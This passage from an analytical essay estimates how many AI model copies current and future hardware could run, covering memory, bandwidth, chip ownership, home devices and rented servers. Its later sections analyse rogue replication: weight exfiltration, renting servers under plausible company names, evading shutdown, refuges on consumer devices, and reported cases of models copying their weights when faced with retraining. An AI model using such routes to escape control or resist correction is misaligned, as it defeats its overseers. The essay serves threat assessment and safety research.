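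This may be too pessimistic for an agent that works on one long task. Epoch AI assumes that every request is new, so the rack has to read the whole prompt each time. An agent's next request is usually its previous text with a little added at the end, so a rack that has kept the KV cache needs to read only the new part. Writing is still slower than with a short text, because the rack must fetch 4.5 GB of cache for every token. With Epoch AI's figures for real bandwidth and delay, about 800 such instances could each write 35 tokens a second, or more with speculative decoding. Each would still use about 14 times as much of the rack as an instance with a short prompt.

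Long texts are common in practice. Half of the agent requests in the DeepSeek tests had prompts of more than 88,000 tokens, and one in ten had more than 272,000. Zhao and Liu note that a coding agent's text can quickly reach 300,000 tokens and sometimes passes a million.

Developers have responded by designing models with smaller caches. In Kimi K3, 24 of the 93 layers keep a cache that grows with the text. The other 69 keep a summary of fixed size, which they update with each token. Based on the dimensions SemiAnalysis lists, the summaries should take about 0.2 GB per instance. The growing cache should take about 14 kilobytes per token if each stored number takes 8 bits. An instance with 128,000 tokens would then need about 2 GB for both, less than half of what Kimi K2.6 needs, although K3 is nearly three times as large. At a million tokens it would need about 15 GB.

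If the owner of eight B300s leaves a tenth of the memory free, about 510 GB remains for instances once Kimi K3 is loaded. This is enough for about 250 instances with 128,000 tokens of context each, or about 35 with a million, provided the software splits the caches among the chips without duplicating them. These estimates consider only memory, and the instances might become too slow to be useful before the machine reached those numbers.

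Idle copies need less GPU memory. While an agent waits for a program to finish or a person to reply, the server can move the agent's KV cache to ordinary memory, which is cheaper and more plentiful, and bring it back later. The B300 server in the DeepSeek tests had 3 TB of ordinary memory for this purpose.

Copies that start from the same text can also share part of a cache. If an instance of Kimi K2.6 has read 128,000 tokens about a company's software and its owner wants 100 copies of it on the same rack, separate caches would take about 450 GB. The copies can instead share one 4.5 GB cache for that text, and each adds its own cache for whatever it reads or writes afterwards. This is close to Shulman's idea of saving a worker in a good state and starting it again whenever needed, and it means an experienced copy needs little more memory than a new one.

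Kimi K3's fixed-size summaries make this slightly harder because the model overwrites them with every token. The server can return directly to an earlier point only if it saved a snapshot there. vLLM saves one at the end of each prompt, and users can set it to save more at regular intervals, such as every 32,000 tokens. To restart an instance from a point between two snapshots, the server has to reprocess the text from the earlier one onward.

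### How long it takes to send the weights

Once the first machine is full, further copies have to run on another machine, which also needs the weights. The weights of Kimi K2.6 take up 500 GB, or 4,000 gigabits, since a byte is 8 bits. In the cluster where Moonshot trained Kimi K2, each server had eight network links of 400 gigabits a second, according to InfoQ (2025). Using all eight, a server could send the weights of Kimi K2.6 in 1.25 seconds.

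The table gives the times for both Kimi models, assuming each connection runs at full speed. The home speeds are typical examples, and the lowest is for uploading, which is slower than downloading on many home connections.

| Connection | Kimi K2.6 (500 GB) | Kimi K3 (1,561 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight data-centre links, 3,200 gigabits/s | 1.25 seconds | 3.9 seconds |
| One data-centre link, 400 gigabits/s | 10 seconds | 31 seconds |
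| Fast home fibre, 1 gigabit/s | 67 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| Home broadband, 100 megabits/s | 11 hours | 35 hours |
| Home upload, 20 megabits/s | 2.3 days | 7.2 days |

The data-centre times are optimistic, since a storage drive may not read or write this fast. The new machine also has to load the weights into its chips and prepare its software. Hyperstack's 32 H100s were ready to answer requests eleven minutes after they started, so this preparation can take far longer than the transfer.

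Sending the weights to many machines need not take much longer than sending them to one, because each machine that receives them can pass them on. If one machine starts with the weights of Kimi K2.6, and every machine that has them sends them to one more in each round, 1,024 machines have them after ten rounds. At 1.25 seconds a round, this would take 12.5 seconds on an ideal network. All the machines could then load the model at the same time if each had enough free memory to hold it.

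## How many copies existing hardware could run

A model's weights can be copied to a thousand machines within minutes, so the number of copies depends mainly on how many suitable machines exist and how much text they can generate. Analysts know the world's stock of AI chips to within a factor of about two. They know much less about how many tokens of output equal a day of a person's work, and estimates of how many copies could run differ by factors of hundreds.

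### From tokens to workers

In October 2025 Epoch AI worked out two rates for converting tokens into human-equivalent workers. The first is based on the speed of human thought, which Epoch AI puts at 380 words a minute, or about 182,000 words (240,000 tokens) over eight hours. Epoch AI chose thinking because people think far more than they speak or write. At 50 words a minute, a fair typing speed, a working day would be only 32,000 tokens, and the same chips would count as more than seven times as many workers.

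The second rate comes from the tokens a model actually uses. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has a collection of software tasks and knows how long each takes a person. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour working day.

Neither rate holds for every kind of work. GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would use thinking about it, so even 240,000 tokens may be too many for a day's worth of translation. The METR rate has the advantage of being measured, but only on software tasks.

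### Seven million workers at OpenAI

To apply these rates, Epoch AI needed the number of tokens GPT-5 produced each day, and estimated it in two ways.

OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used roughly 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models. Epoch AI assumed that these chips reached 5 to 30% of their maximum arithmetic speed, which gives about 10^25 operations a day. It guessed that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so each token takes 100 to 600 billion operations. The chips could then produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

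It then estimated that ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, including hidden reasoning, that is 16 trillion tokens. Customers who connect their own software to the model might add another quarter, for a total of 20 trillion tokens a day.

Combining the two gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI noted that Google's models processed a similar number, a little over 30 trillion a day in July 2025 (980 trillion for the month). But Google's total probably includes input as well as output tokens, so this is a weak check.

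| Tokens in one working day | Workers at 19 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|
| 240,000 (speed of thought) | 79 million |
| 800,000 (METR tasks, low) | 24 million |
| 8 million (METR tasks, high) | 2.4 million |

Epoch AI's overall median estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. The world's largest employer has 2.1 million employees, and the leading AI companies together have perhaps 10,000.

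Epoch AI warned that this doesn't mean OpenAI could do the jobs of 7 million people. The estimate covers only tasks GPT-5 can do, and many tasks were beyond it no matter how much inference it used. It was cheap on the tasks it could do. An hour of debugging that costs $50 to $100 in a programmer's wages would cost $1 to $10 in tokens.

### Dividing by the brain

Epoch AI also tried the method of Karnofsky and Sotala, dividing computing power by the amount one mind needs, with 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain. OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day are about 1.2 × 10^20 a second, enough for roughly 100,000 brains. (Epoch AI's post calls this about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million divided by 100,000 is 70.)

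The gap arises because GPT-5 uses much less computation to produce a stream of words than this method assumes for a brain. At the speed of human thought, about 8.4 tokens a second, it would perform roughly 1 to 5 trillion operations a second, hundreds of times fewer than the 10^15 assumed for a brain. A model can also work 24 hours a day, three times as long as the human worker in the comparison. Using the METR rate reduces this advantage, because the model needs more tokens to do a job than a person would think in the same job.

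A brain also does many things that GPT-5 doesn't, such as controlling a body and learning continuously from experience. If an AI needs something like a brain's full computation to do everything a person can, 100,000 copies may be a better estimate than 7 million. But nobody knows well how much computation a brain performs. The same chips could run 1.2 million minds at the 10^14 FLOP/s that Karnofsky used for one mind, or 12 million at Sotala's 10^13.

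### The world's Blackwell chips

The best starting point for a world total is Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s, together roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. If all of them ran Kimi K2.6 at 35 or more tokens a second for each user, they could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second, depending on prompt length.

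The table converts these totals into running instances, at 35 tokens a second each, and into workers at each of the three rates.

| Prompt length (tokens) | Output tokens per second | Instances | Workers at 240,000 tokens a day | Workers at 800,000 | Workers at 8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 7.2 billion | 2.2 billion | 220 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 2.2 billion | 650 million | 65 million |
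| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 180 million | 54 million | 5.4 million |

The largest number of workers is about 1,300 times the smallest, although the chips and the model are the same throughout. Prompt length accounts for a factor of 40 and the token rate for a factor of 33.

Some of these combinations are more plausible than others. To get 7.2 billion workers, every task has to fit into a short prompt and take no more tokens than a person's thoughts. Software work of the kind METR tests needs long texts and many tokens, and Quilici and colleagues report that long agent jobs now dominate the traffic on commercial systems. This favours the lower right of the table. The bottom row is probably too low for agents, though, since it assumes that the machine rereads the whole prompt for every request. A reasonable reading is that the Blackwell chips could do the work of somewhere between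 ten million and a few hundred million people, on tasks a model like Kimi K2.6 can do. (GPT-5's token rates are a fair match for Kimi K2.6, because the two models score about the same on Epoch AI's general index of ability.)

One can also count agents directly. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recorded sessions of coding agents on a machine. The sessions run for up to 200 turns, and their prompts range from about 5,000 to 131,000 tokens, averaging about 27,000. The test doubles the number of simultaneous agents until replies become too slow, then searches for the largest number the machine can sustain. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the least demanding standard is 20 tokens a second per agent.

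Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GB300 chip. At that rate, the 1.5 million GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could run about 86 million coding agents, which is between the 14 million and 170 million instances in the table for longer prompts.

Nvidia's older H200 ran only 1.4 agents per chip. The GB300 ran 41 times as many, even though it counts as only about two and a half H100-equivalents and the H200 counts as one. Part of the gap may come from software, because Nvidia tuned the GB300's configuration itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and thinks that setup may have more room for improvement. But if even part of the gap comes from the hardware, the 60% of the world's computing power outside the Blackwell chips would add much less than 60% of the agents.

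### Forecasts for 2027

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents could run on the hardware that factories will produce from 2025 to 2027. They started from shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor, because its supply limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, they found that this hardware could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the best models. Each agent can run for 168 hours a week instead of 40, so they would match the working hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is cheaper to run, the same hardware could support 1.9 billion agents, matching the hours of 8 billion employees.

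These figures are based on hours and don't measure how much an agent gets done in them. An agent that spends all night on something a person could finish in ten minutes still counts as 4.2 employees. Li and Bye point out that agents can work much faster than people, but that the quality of their work varies.

The forecasting scenario *AI 2027* has a much smaller number of very fast copies. Its supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projected that the leading AI company would run 300,000 copies in early 2027, each producing 230 tokens a second, and 600,000 by the end of the year, each producing 430. The company would use only 6% of its computing power to run them, because it would need most of the rest for experiments, training and generating data.

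If one worker is counted as 240,000 tokens a day, the early group would equal about 25 million workers and the later one about 93 million. At 8 million tokens a day, they would equal 750,000 and 2.8 million. Depending on which rate is used, 300,000 copies on a small part of one company's chips could produce more or less text than the "7 million workers" of Epoch AI's median estimate.

Dean calculated the numbers from memory and bandwidth, using a chip he expected the company to design for itself. The chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory and 200 times the bandwidth of an H100. The model has 10 trillion parameters, all of them active, and takes up 5 terabytes. That leaves room on each chip for the KV caches of about 440 copies, each with 20,000 tokens of text. A thousand chips could run about 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second.

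The same thousand chips could instead run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each, by spreading each set of weights over ten chips and serving only ten copies from it. Each copy would be 30 times as fast, but total output would fall from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. A company might accept that loss for urgent work in which each step depends on the last. Dean assumed a compromise between the two extremes.

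Much of the result depends on guesses made in April 2025 about hardware and models. A model with 10 trillion active parameters needs nearly 100 times as much arithmetic per token as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and no existing chip resembles the one in the forecast. The projection of the world's total stock of chips has been more accurate. It was 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 20 million. The projections for the end of 2026 and the end of 2027 were 40 million and 100 million.

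Any forecast of this kind also depends on an assumption about how much computation a token from a better model will take. Suppose a company spends 100 days training a model with 10^29 FLOP, then uses the same chips to run copies at the speed of human thought. If a token still takes 300 billion operations, as it might for GPT-5, the chips can run 4.6 billion copies. If the model's size follows the Chinchilla rule, they can run about 24 million, and if each copy needs as much computation as a brain (10^15 FLOP/s), only 12 million. If the model needed ten times as many tokens as a person's thoughts to do the same work, the first two figures would fall tenfold, but the brain-based figure wouldn't change. The computation per token and the number of tokens per task therefore affect the forecast more than the exact number of chips.

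### Who uses the chips now

These estimates show that the world has enough hardware to run a very large number of copies of present models, but not that any of this hardware is available.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Not all of them were running, because data centres need time to install new chips. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were in operation, and if it takes six, about 12 million. The remaining 4 to 8 million were idle, but they could not run any software until they were installed.

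Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives separate estimates for five leading developers, covering research, training and inference together.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
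| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The middle estimates add up to 6.1 million chips, which is 38% of those operating if there were 16 million and 51% if there were 12 million. Epoch AI thinks the true share was probably under half.

The rest of the chips had other users. Google says about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which includes outside customers. In mid-2025, Meta was using roughly half of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see. Smaller AI developers, companies running open-weight models, and people working on video, biology and robotics probably use much of the remainder.

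According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and half for inference in 2025, while research had a larger share in 2024. The 2025 split roughly matches the even split that Epoch AI predicted from its reasoning about training and inference.

### Is any of it spare?

The market for chips suggests that little of this capacity is spare. By May 2026 the hourly price of renting one had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Anthropic had lowered its customers' usage limits at busy times and offered them incentives to work at quieter ones. In November, Epoch AI still said that demand for AI chips exceeded supply.

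Epoch AI also estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of a fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens processed, both by Google and by all providers together, was growing about 10-fold. The world has about 30 million programmers, and roughly half used AI daily in 2025. If all the daily users consumed as many tokens as employees at Meta, or as many as Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers, they alone would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The Blackwell chips can supply only 500 million a second with prompts of 128,000 tokens.

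Actual token use is harder to reconcile with a shortage. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers combined process about 5 billion tokens a second. This total probably counts both the tokens models read and those they write. If models read 25 tokens for each one they write, the total includes about 190 million output tokens a second, or 3% of what the Blackwell chips could produce with prompts of that length.

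Several things could explain this. The leading closed models may be much larger than Kimi K2.6, and many of the chips are used for research. Companies also need enough machines for their busiest hours, so some machines must have less to do at night. And chips can be fully occupied while running well below their maximum arithmetic speed. Epoch AI assumed 5 to 30% of that maximum for OpenAI's chips. Machines that customers have already rented may therefore have a good deal of unused capacity, but an AI's controller would need better software or scheduling to use it.

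Chips already in use could run copies if their current work stopped. Epoch AI based its estimate of 7 million workers at OpenAI on only the 44% of chips that were running models for users. If the company had stopped all research and training and used every chip for inference, the same method would have given about 16 million. If it had also stopped serving customers, all 16 million could have worked on its own projects, but it would have lost most of its revenue. A company that had just built an AI that could replace its researchers might do this for a few weeks. Continuing for longer would be much harder, because the company would still have to pay rent on the chips without that revenue.

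A developer can also rent another company's chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. xAI had built Colossus 1 to train and run its own models, so the deal gave a rival the use of a large amount of existing hardware. The two companies had to negotiate the deal, and Anthropic may have paid well above the normal price.

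An AI that could do most office jobs would make such deals much easier to afford. At the prices and speeds in the previous section, a coding agent on a full server costs about 12 cents an hour, or roughly $1,000 a year. If it did work worth $50,000 a year, its owner could pay many times the present rent and still make a profit, while a company that uses chips to recommend videos probably couldn't. The AI's owner would then get the chips as contracts expired or their holders agreed to sell. But if several developers had similar AIs, they would bid against one another, and none would get most of the hardware.

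The location of chips also affects who can rent them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. An American company could therefore get access to most of the world's chips under US law, and the US government could presumably requisition them in an emergency. A Chinese developer has much less computing power available at home.

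In the original argument, the surplus hardware was mostly computers that nobody was using well. There is still a surplus today in the sense that H/h is in the millions for current models, but almost every chip has an owner who bought it to run AI and is already using it for that. So a, the fraction an AI's controller can use, depends more on contracts and money than on how quickly a file can be copied.

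### How fast the stock is growing

Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Total computing power, measured in 8-bit operations, grew only 2.6-fold. The larger figure uses Epoch AI's index for inference. Li (2026) proposes this index as a better guide than FLOP/s alone in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. A comparison of the GB300 with the H200 suggests that newer chips have improved most in the respects that matter for processing long texts and serving many users.

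At 4.6-fold growth a year, capacity doubles about every five and a half months and grows 21-fold in two years. The number of copies the world could run when the first human-level AI appears therefore depends a lot on the date. A six-month delay would double that number, with no change to the AI.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). Even so, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025.

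The leading developers' share of the world's chips is also likely to rise. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's operating chips at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and their computing power grew fourfold each year while the world's grew threefold, they would use about 80% within five years. A company in that position could fill a large part of the world's hardware with copies without anyone else's permission, although it would have to displace its own customers and research.

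Neither trend can continue for long unless the economy becomes much larger. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading developers use most of the chips, their computing power can keep growing fourfold a year only if this spending more than doubles annually.

Demand might also grow more slowly than the supply of computing power. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the computing power available at the end of 2027 served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion, even if it kept growing fivefold a year. At those prices, 60 to 80% of the chips meant for customers would be idle. Prices would fall and attract new users, but many modern AI chips could be idle for a while, which is much closer to the overhang that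 Bostrom and the others described.

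## Whether copies could run outside large data centres

An AI acting without its developer's permission has to find its own machines, and early authors mostly imagined it using ordinary computers on the internet. In Yudkowsky's scenario the AI takes over poorly defended computers, and in Sotala's 12,000 copies run on a botnet of home computers.

A single home computer has too little memory to run a copy of a large model. If each computer has 16 GB of memory, with 12 GB free, it would take 42 of them to hold the 500 GB of weights for one copy of Kimi K2.6, and 131 for Kimi K3. Sotala's copies also had to be spread across many homes, but because each computer had too little processing power. The main shortage now is memory.

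A single home computer can run Kimi K2.6 by reading the weights from a large, fast storage drive. The model uses 16 GB of weights for each token, so with a drive that reads 10 GB a second it would produce one token every 1.6 seconds, or 54,000 a day. If it needed as many tokens as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks, it would take between two days and nearly three weeks to do software work that takes a person an hour.

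### One model across many homes

The simplest way to split a model across home computers is to give each one a few consecutive layers of the network. Each computer runs a token through its layers and sends the result to the next computer. The last one chooses the next token and sends it back to the first. The first computer can't start processing a token until the last has chosen it, so each token has to pass through every computer before work on the next can begin.

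The result that one computer sends to the next is small. For a model like Kimi K2.6 it is about 7,000 numbers, or 14 kilobytes. Most of the time goes on waiting for signals to arrive. With plausible figures for a chain of 42 homes, one token takes:

- 30 milliseconds for a signal to reach the next home, plus 6 to upload 14 kilobytes at 20 megabits a second, or 36 milliseconds per step
- 42 steps × 36 milliseconds ≈ 1.5 seconds
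- about 0.3 seconds more for the computers to read 16 GB of weights from memory at 50 GB a second

The total is about 1.8 seconds per token, slightly worse than one computer with a good drive. Faster broadband would barely help, because the 30-millisecond delay would remain. Using fewer homes would help more. If each had a 32 GB graphics card, about 20 homes could hold the model, and a token would take roughly 0.7 seconds.

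The chain's one advantage over the single computer is that while one copy's token is in one home, the other 41 computers can work on tokens for other copies. With a little extra memory for the copies' KV caches, the chain could run dozens of copies, each writing about 25 words a minute. Long texts would be a problem, though. For the chain to read 128,000 tokens, each home would have to upload about 1.8 GB, which takes 12 minutes at 20 megabits a second.

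In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic studied whether AI could spread across devices much weaker than those in data centres. According to Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, the team bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and connected them. Together the boxes ran a model with 26 billion weights at 0.39 tokens a second, or about 18 words a minute. The weak processors probably account for much of the slowness. The boxes likely shared a local network, in which case they would have run the model even more slowly from 15 different homes.

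Even a very large number of such devices would do little work. A million TV boxes in groups of 15 could run about 67,000 copies, which at 0.39 tokens a second each would produce about 26,000 tokens a second in total. Epoch AI estimates that a single GB200 rack produces about 400,000 tokens a second with Kimi K2.6, a far larger model. Running several copies on each group of boxes might narrow the gap, but the boxes have little spare memory.

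### What one graphics card can run

A model small enough to fit on one machine does not need to be split across several. In August 2025, Epoch AI calculated how large a model would fit on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB of memory that cost under $2,500. After setting aside memory for 8,000 tokens of text and for the software, it found that the card could hold about 40 billion weights at roughly 4 bits each.

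Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models that fit on a top gaming graphics card with the best models of any size. The small models were 6 to 7.5 months behind on three measures, including GPQA-diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They were about 12 months behind on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion weights, scored 74% on GPQA-diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. But xAI's Grok 4, released the same month as EXAONE 4.0, scored 87%.

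The true lag is probably longer because, as Epoch AI notes, developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. Reasoning also takes up memory. In Epoch AI's example, if a model writes 20,000 tokens before it answers, the KV cache grows from about 7 GB to 15 GB, and the largest model that fits on the card shrinks from 40 billion weights to about 25 billion.

Forecasts of when a gaming card could run a model as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, differ by about a year. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that this open-weight model was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2. If models that fit on a gaming card lag by 6 to 12 months, one should reach that level between June and December 2026. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, expected a 32 GB card to run a model as good as GLM-5.2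 only in late 2027, about two years after GPT-5.2, and called this estimate conservative. The later date may be the better guide, because the first estimate comes mostly from tests with short questions, while an AI surviving on its own would need to do long tasks reliably.

A lag of a year or two means that the first digital mind to match a human couldn't spread to gaming computers when it appeared. By the time a model that good could run on a gaming card, the developer of the original could have been running copies of it for a year or more, and would probably have a better model.

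The small model would also be a different model, with its own weights. An AI that wanted to run on gaming cards could train a small model to imitate it, but it would need enough computing power for the training, and the small model might not share its goals, a risk it would avoid by copying its own weights. For an AI that wants to preserve itself, the copying premise therefore applies only to machines large enough to run those weights.

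### Rented servers

Such machines are easy to rent. At Spheron's price, renting the eight-chip B300 server that can hold Kimi K3 costs about $409,000 a year. This is too much for most households but affordable for many small companies.

The best models that anyone can download are also close to the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI found a four-month lag since January 2026. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched the overall performance of a closed model released six months earlier. In hacking and computer security, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

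A closed model would first have to get its weights out of its developer's systems. If Quilici and colleagues are right that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 are about the size of Kimi K3, a single rented server could hold either one. Anthropic's security would then be the main obstacle, since anyone with a credit card and a plausible company name can get a suitable machine.

A small share of the world's hardware could support a large population of copies. Suppose an AI rents 100 servers with eight B300s each, for about $41 million a year. Quilici and colleagues measured 384 coding agents per server, so 100 servers could run 38,400. The 800 chips have the computing power of roughly 2,000 H100s, or 0.01% of what manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. In the formula N = a × H / h, a is therefore one ten-thousandth, but H / h is so large that N is still in the tens of thousands.

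Paying for servers could be harder for a rogue AI than finding them. In 2024 METR described a threat it called rogue replication, in which AI agents acquire resources and evade attempts to shut them down. Each agent on these servers would need to earn only about $1,100 a year to cover its share of the rent. But if it runs on an open-weight model, anyone can run the same model at the same cost and sell the same work, without having to hide who is behind it. Competition would push the price of that work towards the cost of the hardware, as in Hanson's account of uploads, and leave the rogue agents little money to expand. They could avoid that competition through fraud and theft, but this would give police and banks a reason to look for the culprit. An AI with abilities that no public model has yet could charge more, but only until open-weight models caught up, which at present takes a few months.

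### Tests of self-replication

Researchers have mostly tested whether a model can copy itself when somebody tells it to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a set of 20 evaluations called RepliBench, which covers obtaining weights and computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. One task is to buy computing time from a cloud company. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these evaluations. By summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

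RepliBench uses simplified tasks and scores them separately, whereas a real attempt would have to complete every stage in a row. If each of four stages had a 60% chance of success and any failure ended the attempt, only 13% of attempts would succeed. The models were also weaker at the later stages, installing a copy and keeping it running. AISI concluded that current models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

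In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues tested the whole sequence. They set up a server with one deliberate weakness and told an AI agent on another machine to break in and install a working copy of a model. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models don't have access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B.

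| Model | Success when it didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

The right-hand column counts refusals as failures. Refusals made a large difference for some models, but they are a weak safeguard in open-weight models because a user can remove them with further training.

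Breaking into the server was often easier than setting up a working copy. Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the server in all 37 runs in which it didn't refuse, but got a copy working in only six. Successive versions of Claude improved mostly at setting up the copy, which is the kind of routine technical work that developers train their models to do well.

Qwen3.6-27B is small enough to run on a gaming card, though it ran here on a single data-centre chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. In a further experiment, the researchers gave it one instruction on a machine in Canada and no help after that. It copied itself to a server in the United States, and that copy made another in Finland, which made a third in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The larger Qwen3.5-122B succeeded less often at later steps in a chain, in 9% of attempts at the second step and 6% at the third.

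If every copy tried to copy itself once an hour and a third of the attempts succeeded, one copy would become about a thousand in a day. But each attempt needs a new server that has a suitable chip and is open to attack. The researchers told the agent where to find its targets, which they had built without the defences a real company would normally have. Air and colleagues note that only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have suitable chips. They think that finding vulnerable ones is probably the main bottleneck, but they didn't test this step.

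Household devices are far more numerous, and their owners rarely check them. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, a model with 9 billion weights got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the separate steps of replication but made mistakes when doing them all in sequence. GLM-5.2 could do the whole sequence in a simplified setting, reaching all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials. Saxton reports this result as an upper bound because the researchers had left a normal security check switched off.

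As of October 2026, GLM-5.2 could spread, but its roughly 750 billion weights made it too big for any TV box. Models small enough for the devices couldn't yet spread reliably. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach GLM-5.2's level at this task by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

One estimate is that a population of copies on vulnerable consumer devices might take days to double. At three days per doubling, one copy would become a million in two months, if it didn't run out of vulnerable devices first. This is slow compared with what early authors pictured, and copies on TV boxes would get very little done. The main worry is that they would be hard to get rid of, because they have no central point to switch off. An AI might use such devices as a refuge until it found better hardware. Rented servers can run capable copies, but a cloud company can shut them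 down as soon as it works out what they are doing.

None of this shows that a model would try to copy itself without instructions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes two tests that address this question more directly. In one, an agent must keep a busy online service running, and in the other, an automatic process keeps shutting down parts of the service. In either test, an agent might copy itself to do its job. Air and colleagues cite earlier work in which more than half of the models tried to replicate under similar pressures. They also cite experiments in which Claude 3 Opus often tried to copy its weights elsewhere after researchers had trained it on documents about plans to retrain it for harmful purposes. AISI, by contrast, had reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations.

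Anthropic and OpenAI gave autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies while models' measured ability to do it was rising. Anthropic's policy at first treated this ability as a reason for stricter safeguards. In 2024 the company made it a "checkpoint" for further assessment, and in 2026 it removed replication from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, where it no longer affects whether the company can release a model. These decisions are easier to defend for a model that needs a rack of chips than for one that runs on a gaming card, because police can't search every home that has such a card.

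### Where suitable hardware is now

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold enough GB200 and GB300 chips to make about 425,000 machines with eight chips each. Each machine would have enough memory for Kimi K2.6 and hundreds of instances of it. Sotala's botnet had fewer machines, none of which could run a mind by itself. The total is also far more than the hundreds of supercomputers that Loosemore and Goertzel thought a massive effort might produce.

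This hardware is much easier to find than a botnet. A handful of companies design nearly all of it, most of it is in large data centres that use a lot of power, and Epoch AI can estimate who uses a large part of it. A government searching for rogue copies of a large model would know where to start, but it would still have to pick out a few hundred servers, rented through ordinary-looking companies, from several hundred thousand that run much the same software for legitimate customers.

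## Whether more copies mean more capability

A million copies can do a million separate jobs. The returns premise is harder to judge when the copies must work together on one job, such as designing a better AI. The writers from 2008 to 2014 expected copies to do this better than people, because they would all want the same thing and could share whatever any of them learned.

### Copies with the same goals

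Sotala started from a problem the economist Mancur Olson described in 1965. Large groups of self-interested people often fail to get something they all want, because each person's contribution makes almost no difference and everyone benefits whether or not they contributed. Small companies that would all gain from a new law, for example, may each leave the lobbying to the others. Sotala thought engineers might build minds with no self-interest, especially if many copies existed and losing one wouldn't threaten the group's purpose. Such a group would lose nothing to free-riders and wouldn't have to use resources to enforce co-operation. Muehlhauser and Salamon, and later Bostrom, called a group of copies with a common goal a "copy clan".

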